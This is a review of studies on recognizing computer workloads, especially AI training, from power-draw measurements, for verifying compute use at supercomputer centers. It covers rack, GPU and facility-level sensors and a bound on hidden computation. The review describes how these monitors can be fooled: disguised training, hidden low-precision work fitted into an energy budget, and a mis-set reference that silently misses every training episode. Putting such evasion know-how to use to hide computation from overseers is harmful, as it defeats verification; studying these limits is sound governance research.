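In *Catch Me If You Can*, Bogdan Copos and Sean Peisert tried to recognize programs using a single sensor for a 36-node rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The sensor recorded the current 120 times a second while the rack ran each small scientific benchmark 50 times. The researchers described each two-second window by 24 numbers and trained a random forest on groups of four windows.

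Of the ten programs that ran long enough to test, six had F-scores above 0.85, including three at 1.0. The lowest scores were 0.50 for EP, 0.28 for IS and 0.06 for CG. EP draws an almost constant current, which leaves little pattern to learn. The classifier recognized every sample of IS, a sorting program, but mislabeled so many other samples as IS that only 17% of its IS labels were right.

A real rack usually runs several jobs at once. Copos and Peisert simulated this by summing recorded traces, and average accuracy fell as they added more programs. Precision and recall for MINIFE, a finite element code that draws a lot of power, were still about 93% with ten other programs added. But summed traces leave out any slowdown that jobs cause each other through a shared network.

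Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues repeated the idea in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (2021), with meters between the wall socket and a single IBM server. They took 200 readings a second while the server ran six of the NAS benchmarks, and tested their classifier on whole runs kept out of training. The average F1 score was 98% for versions whose threads share memory, run in one fixed setup, and 85% for MPI versions run with varying numbers of processes. The classifier could also tell the shared-memory versions from the MPI versions with an F1 score of 88%, so a power trace seems to depend on how a program is written as well as on what it computes.

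Both experiments used only CPUs and scientific programs. In *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024) studied users' real jobs on Summit, including AI jobs, but their readings came from the operator's sensors. They averaged each job's power over its nodes and over ten-second intervals, then divided the run into quarters. For each quarter, they calculated the average power and counted rises and falls of different sizes. Clustering these features gave the 119 power patterns that their classifier recognized with 86% accuracy on a random split.

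When Karimi and colleagues sorted the jobs by scientific field, most machine learning jobs fell into the high-power group of compute-intensive patterns, and so did most aerodynamics jobs. Minos found similar overlaps with much more frequent readings. Ten-second averages also hide the power changes from most individual training steps, so a verifier would need a faster meter to use their repeating pattern as evidence.

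### The mark of a weight update

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured much closer to the chip. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that detects changes in current without touching the circuit, around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The coil doesn't respond to a steady current, so the traces show fluctuations but not average power.

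The team recorded 17 open language models during inference, ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning of a small set of added weights, and training that combines several batches before each update. They recorded each model ten times on each task, for 680 traces, and collected another 250 from 25 non-AI workloads. A two-stage random forest, similar in design to Rahman and Tajdari's, labeled 97% of the traces correctly when the test models were absent from its training data, compared with the 55% that labeling everything "training" would have scored.

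Training can be distinguished from inference mainly because it updates the model's weights at the end of each step, which inference does not do. The forward and backward passes consist largely of big matrix multiplications, which keep the arithmetic units busy. During the update, the GPU reads every weight and its correction from memory, does a little arithmetic and writes the new weight back. Memory speed limits this phase, so the current briefly fluctuates less and more slowly.

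Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training trace contained at least one complete update. If a large training run took ten seconds per step, a five-second trace would miss the update about half the time, so a verifier would have to record for longer. GPUs in a large run also wait for one another, which could create other periods of low power that a single GPU doesn't have. The extreme sampling rate seems less important, since accuracy was still 94.6% when the team kept only one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second.

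Of the 25 non-AI workloads, one was an idle GPU and the others were single operations repeated in a loop, such as matrix multiplication, sorting, copying memory and generating random numbers. None was a simulation. The closest to scientific computing were two kinds of Fourier transform and sparse matrix-vector multiplication. Several others, such as convolution and softmax, are building blocks of neural networks.

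A real simulation alternates between different operations. Molecular dynamics, for example, does a lot of arithmetic to compute the forces, then mostly reads and writes memory to move the atoms. Power could therefore dip in every time step, as it does during the weight update in every training step. The dips would probably come much more often than in training, which might be enough to distinguish simulation from training, but the 930 traces contain no data to test this.

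### Flagging departures from declared work

These classifiers learn from examples of training. Kimpson instead modeled only the work that an operator declares, so that anything else would stand out. The experiment used the same kind of probe to record an H200 for 23.4 hours, at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was a small language model generating text, the same model processing prompts, and an idle GPU.

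The method has four steps:

1. Record the declared work on several days and reduce each five-second window to 25 numbers.
2. Fit an isolation forest to these windows. The forest repeatedly splits the data at random points, and a window unlike the others ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score.
3. Set a threshold that 5% of the windows from separate recordings of declared work exceed.
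4. Raise an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

On the test day, Kimpson inserted 192 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, into declared inference. The recording cut four of them short. The monitor detected all of the other 188, with a median delay of three seconds. In 47 cases, an alarm was already on when the episode began, presumably because of the previous episode.

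The monitor also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none during the 28.5 minutes of inference, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day on one busy GPU. A verifier would need much longer recordings of active work to know how often the monitor interrupts honest operators.

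This approach would work poorly at a supercomputer center where users bring new programs every day. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. That is correct under its rules, but a new climate model would presumably set it off just as an undeclared training run would. The monitor even flagged all prompt reading on the same model and GPU when Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings. In a separate check, a reference recorded in a single session flagged 29% of the text generation from other days.

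A center would therefore have to record each new program in several sessions before users could run it freely. Users also keep changing their programs, and nobody knows how many of the 175 ICON program files in the SIREN trial would need their own recordings.

Permitted AI training is a bigger obstacle. If a center allows some training, its reference has to include training. When training made up 7% of the windows used to fit the forest, the monitor no longer flagged any part of another full fine-tuning run. A center could use the method to enforce a ban on all training, but probably not a limit on each project's training.

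A mistake in the reference can also go unnoticed. In one test, Kimpson fitted the forest to text generation only but set the threshold with recordings of both text generation and an idle GPU. The forest gave the idle windows such high anomaly scores that the threshold rose above the scores for training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes but raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working. A verifier can catch this failure by running a known training job and checking that the alarm goes off.

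The approach suits machines with a short, stable list of programs, such as those a weather service uses to run the same forecast model several times a day. An agreement could also require the operator to declare every program, as Kimpson suggests, so that any departure would justify an inquiry. Such a requirement might be acceptable at a facility under inspection, but it would change how an academic center works.

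### One meter for a whole facility

When thousands of GPUs train one model, they all compute at once and then all wait while they exchange gradients, so the building's total power can rise and fall about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for this cycle and tested it on simulated power data. The training part of the simulation follows a published model, in which power drops by about 30% while the GPUs communicate. The team wrote the inference part and hasn't checked it against measurements.

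The cycle is hard to follow because its speed drifts when a GPU overheats or the network becomes congested. A simple test for a strong signal at one frequency detected 98% of the training runs when the speed was stable, but only 59% when it typically drifted by 0.1 cycles per second.

The new detector follows the drift. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second in every frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

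score = (sum of contrasts − number of frequency steps moved) / number of frames

The contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a frequency's strength and the median strength in its frame. A cycle that is ten times stronger than the median in every frame has a contrast of 2.3. If it moves by one frequency step every second frame, the penalty is about 0.5 per frame and the score is about 1.8. The threshold was about 0.91, and an inference record that the team plotted scored 0.73. Noise can be briefly strong at one frequency, but it rarely stays strong along a slowly changing path.

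The detector found every undisguised training run at moderate drift and 96% of them at the largest drift tested, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%, so the reading intervals common at supercomputer centers are too long.

A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute record would mean about three false alarms a day. Combining the day's records reduces that number, and the team's rule for combining them produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

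In the simulated facility, the training run accounts for 90% of the changing load in the main tests and at least 20% in every test. On a shared supercomputer such as Perlmutter, a 64-node job would occupy only 3.6% of the GPU nodes, with many other jobs behind the same meter. A verifier there might need a meter on every rack to find anything but the largest runs.

### Simulations with regular time steps

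The detector identifies a persistent cycle, whatever causes it. To see how much this matters, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model:

- complete training steps whose updates the program discards
- the calculation of gradients without any updates
- a loop of non-AI calculations
- a GPU's power controller switching up and down
- inference requests that arrive in regular waves

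They also gave the verifier three classifiers that used more information than the detector's score. All three separated training from ordinary inference perfectly, but they also labeled at least 97% of the records from each of the five loads as training.

The result partly follows from the test's design. The team deliberately made its non-AI loop resemble training by using the training model with more gradual changes in power. The test shows that a simulation with such a cycle would trigger the alarm, but it doesn't show how many simulations have one. The researchers also argue more generally that if two programs produce the same power records, any detector that has only those records must flag both equally often, and neither a better classifier nor a faster meter would help.

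Simulations can plausibly produce such a cycle. The detector searches for cycles that last between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. An obvious candidate is a large simulation that takes one second per time step and in which all the GPUs pause together for a halo exchange. Many simulations have much shorter steps, but their power can also vary in slower cycles. For example, if a climate model takes 50 milliseconds per step and runs a computationally heavy radiation calculation every 20 steps, its power could rise once a second, in the middle of the search range.

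Very short steps can also produce a false slow cycle. At 20 instantaneous readings a second, a load that repeats 101 times a second appears to repeat once a second. Averaging each reading over half a second would shrink this false signal to less than 1% of its original size, and the detector still works with that much averaging.

The strength of the cycle matters too. If processors in a simulation wait at different moments, their dips in power partly cancel out at the building's input. Two simulations with the same time step could therefore produce very different signals at the detector.

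Hardware can add its own power cycles. In measurements of a real A100 GPU, the power controller produced a cycle at about 0.3 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This should matter less in a large facility because the controllers aren't synchronized. Across 10,000 GPUs, the combined size of these independent cycles would be roughly 100 times that of one GPU's, while a synchronized training cycle would be 10,000 times as large.

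Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could keep a list of each facility's known cycles, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. At a center with new programs every day, the list would need constant updates. After an alarm, it might be more practical to ask which job caused the cycle and re-run part of it. If the job is a simulation, the re-run should show the same time per step and changes in power.

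### How much computation power readings can rule out

Even if a meter can't identify a program, it might limit how much hidden computation is possible, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate that limit in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. This is difficult because the energy used per operation varies widely. In tests on an A100, it ranged from 0.79 trillionths of a joule for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 trillionths for 32-bit arithmetic on the most demanding numbers.

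Suppose an operator declares 16-bit work that uses 42% of a GPU's capacity. Each declared operation could cost anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the numbers involved. The operator could do the work at the low cost, let the verifier assume the high cost, and spend the difference on hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 each. Uncertainty about the GPU's background power leaves room for a further 0.26 of its capacity. Hidden work also has to fit into the remaining time, in which 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast:

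limit from energy: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16

limit from time: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

Both limits are fractions of the GPU's 16-bit capacity, and an operator could hide the most work at a declared share of 42%. In the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work that exceeds the GPU's entire 16-bit capacity. This upper bound may not be achievable, but the team ran a schedule that hid 0.41 of that capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

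The bound falls to 0.34 if the verifier re-runs the declared work to measure its energy use and also knows the GPU's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet measure from outside. Further assumptions, including that hidden work uses at least as much energy as two measured pieces of a language model, reduce the bound to 0.059.

Even 0.059 leaves room for a lot of hidden computation on a large machine. If that figure for one GPU applied to all of Perlmutter, which the study does not establish, the power readings couldn't rule out 10²³ hidden operations over about nine days.

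The bound would probably be weaker at a scientific center. Many simulations spend much of their time waiting for memory, and Kimpson and colleagues expect energy use to vary more in such programs than in the matrix multiplications and parts of a language model they measured. A wider range of possible energy use for declared simulations would leave more energy unexplained, unless the verifier re-ran the simulations.

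### Choosing where to measure

| Study | Sensor position | Readings per second | Data | Simulation codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Catch Me If You Can* | Supply of a 36-node rack | 120 | Real, with computer-made mixtures | Benchmarks and small versions of scientific codes |
| Köhler and colleagues | Wall supply of one server | 200 | Real | Benchmarks |
| Karimi and colleagues | Operator's sensors in each node | 1, averaged over ten seconds | Real | Users' own jobs |
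| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply cables of one GPU | 10 million | Real | None |
| Kimpson | Supply cables of one GPU | About 200,000 | Real | None |
| Kimpson and colleagues, on detecting training | Facility input | 20, with at least 2 needed | Simulated | None; one artificial non-AI loop |
| Kimpson and colleagues, on the amount of computation | Energy counter on the GPU, in place of an outside meter | Totals over 1.5 to 10 seconds | Real | None |

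The sensors closest to the chip give the most detail, but a verifier would need one for every GPU, and Perlmutter has 7,168. At 200,000 readings a second and two bytes per reading, the sensors would produce about 2.9 GB every second, so each would have to do most of its analysis locally. Inspectors would also need access to the inside of every node to install the sensors and check them for tampering. A facility meter is far easier to install and protect, but it records only the combined load.

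Disguising training lowered the detection rate in some of these studies, but usually made training slower or learning less efficient. At a scientific center, legitimate simulations that get mistaken for training may be a more common problem than disguised training, and none of the AI training detectors in the table was tested on a production simulation code. *Comparing Power Signatures of HPC Workloads* contrasts machine learning with simulation, so it would be a good starting point for choosing test programs.

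Kimpson and colleagues plan to use an external meter to measure real training on many GPUs. If they also ran a few production simulations on the same GPUs, with time steps both inside and outside the detector's range, they would get the first direct estimate of how often the detector mistakes a simulation for training.
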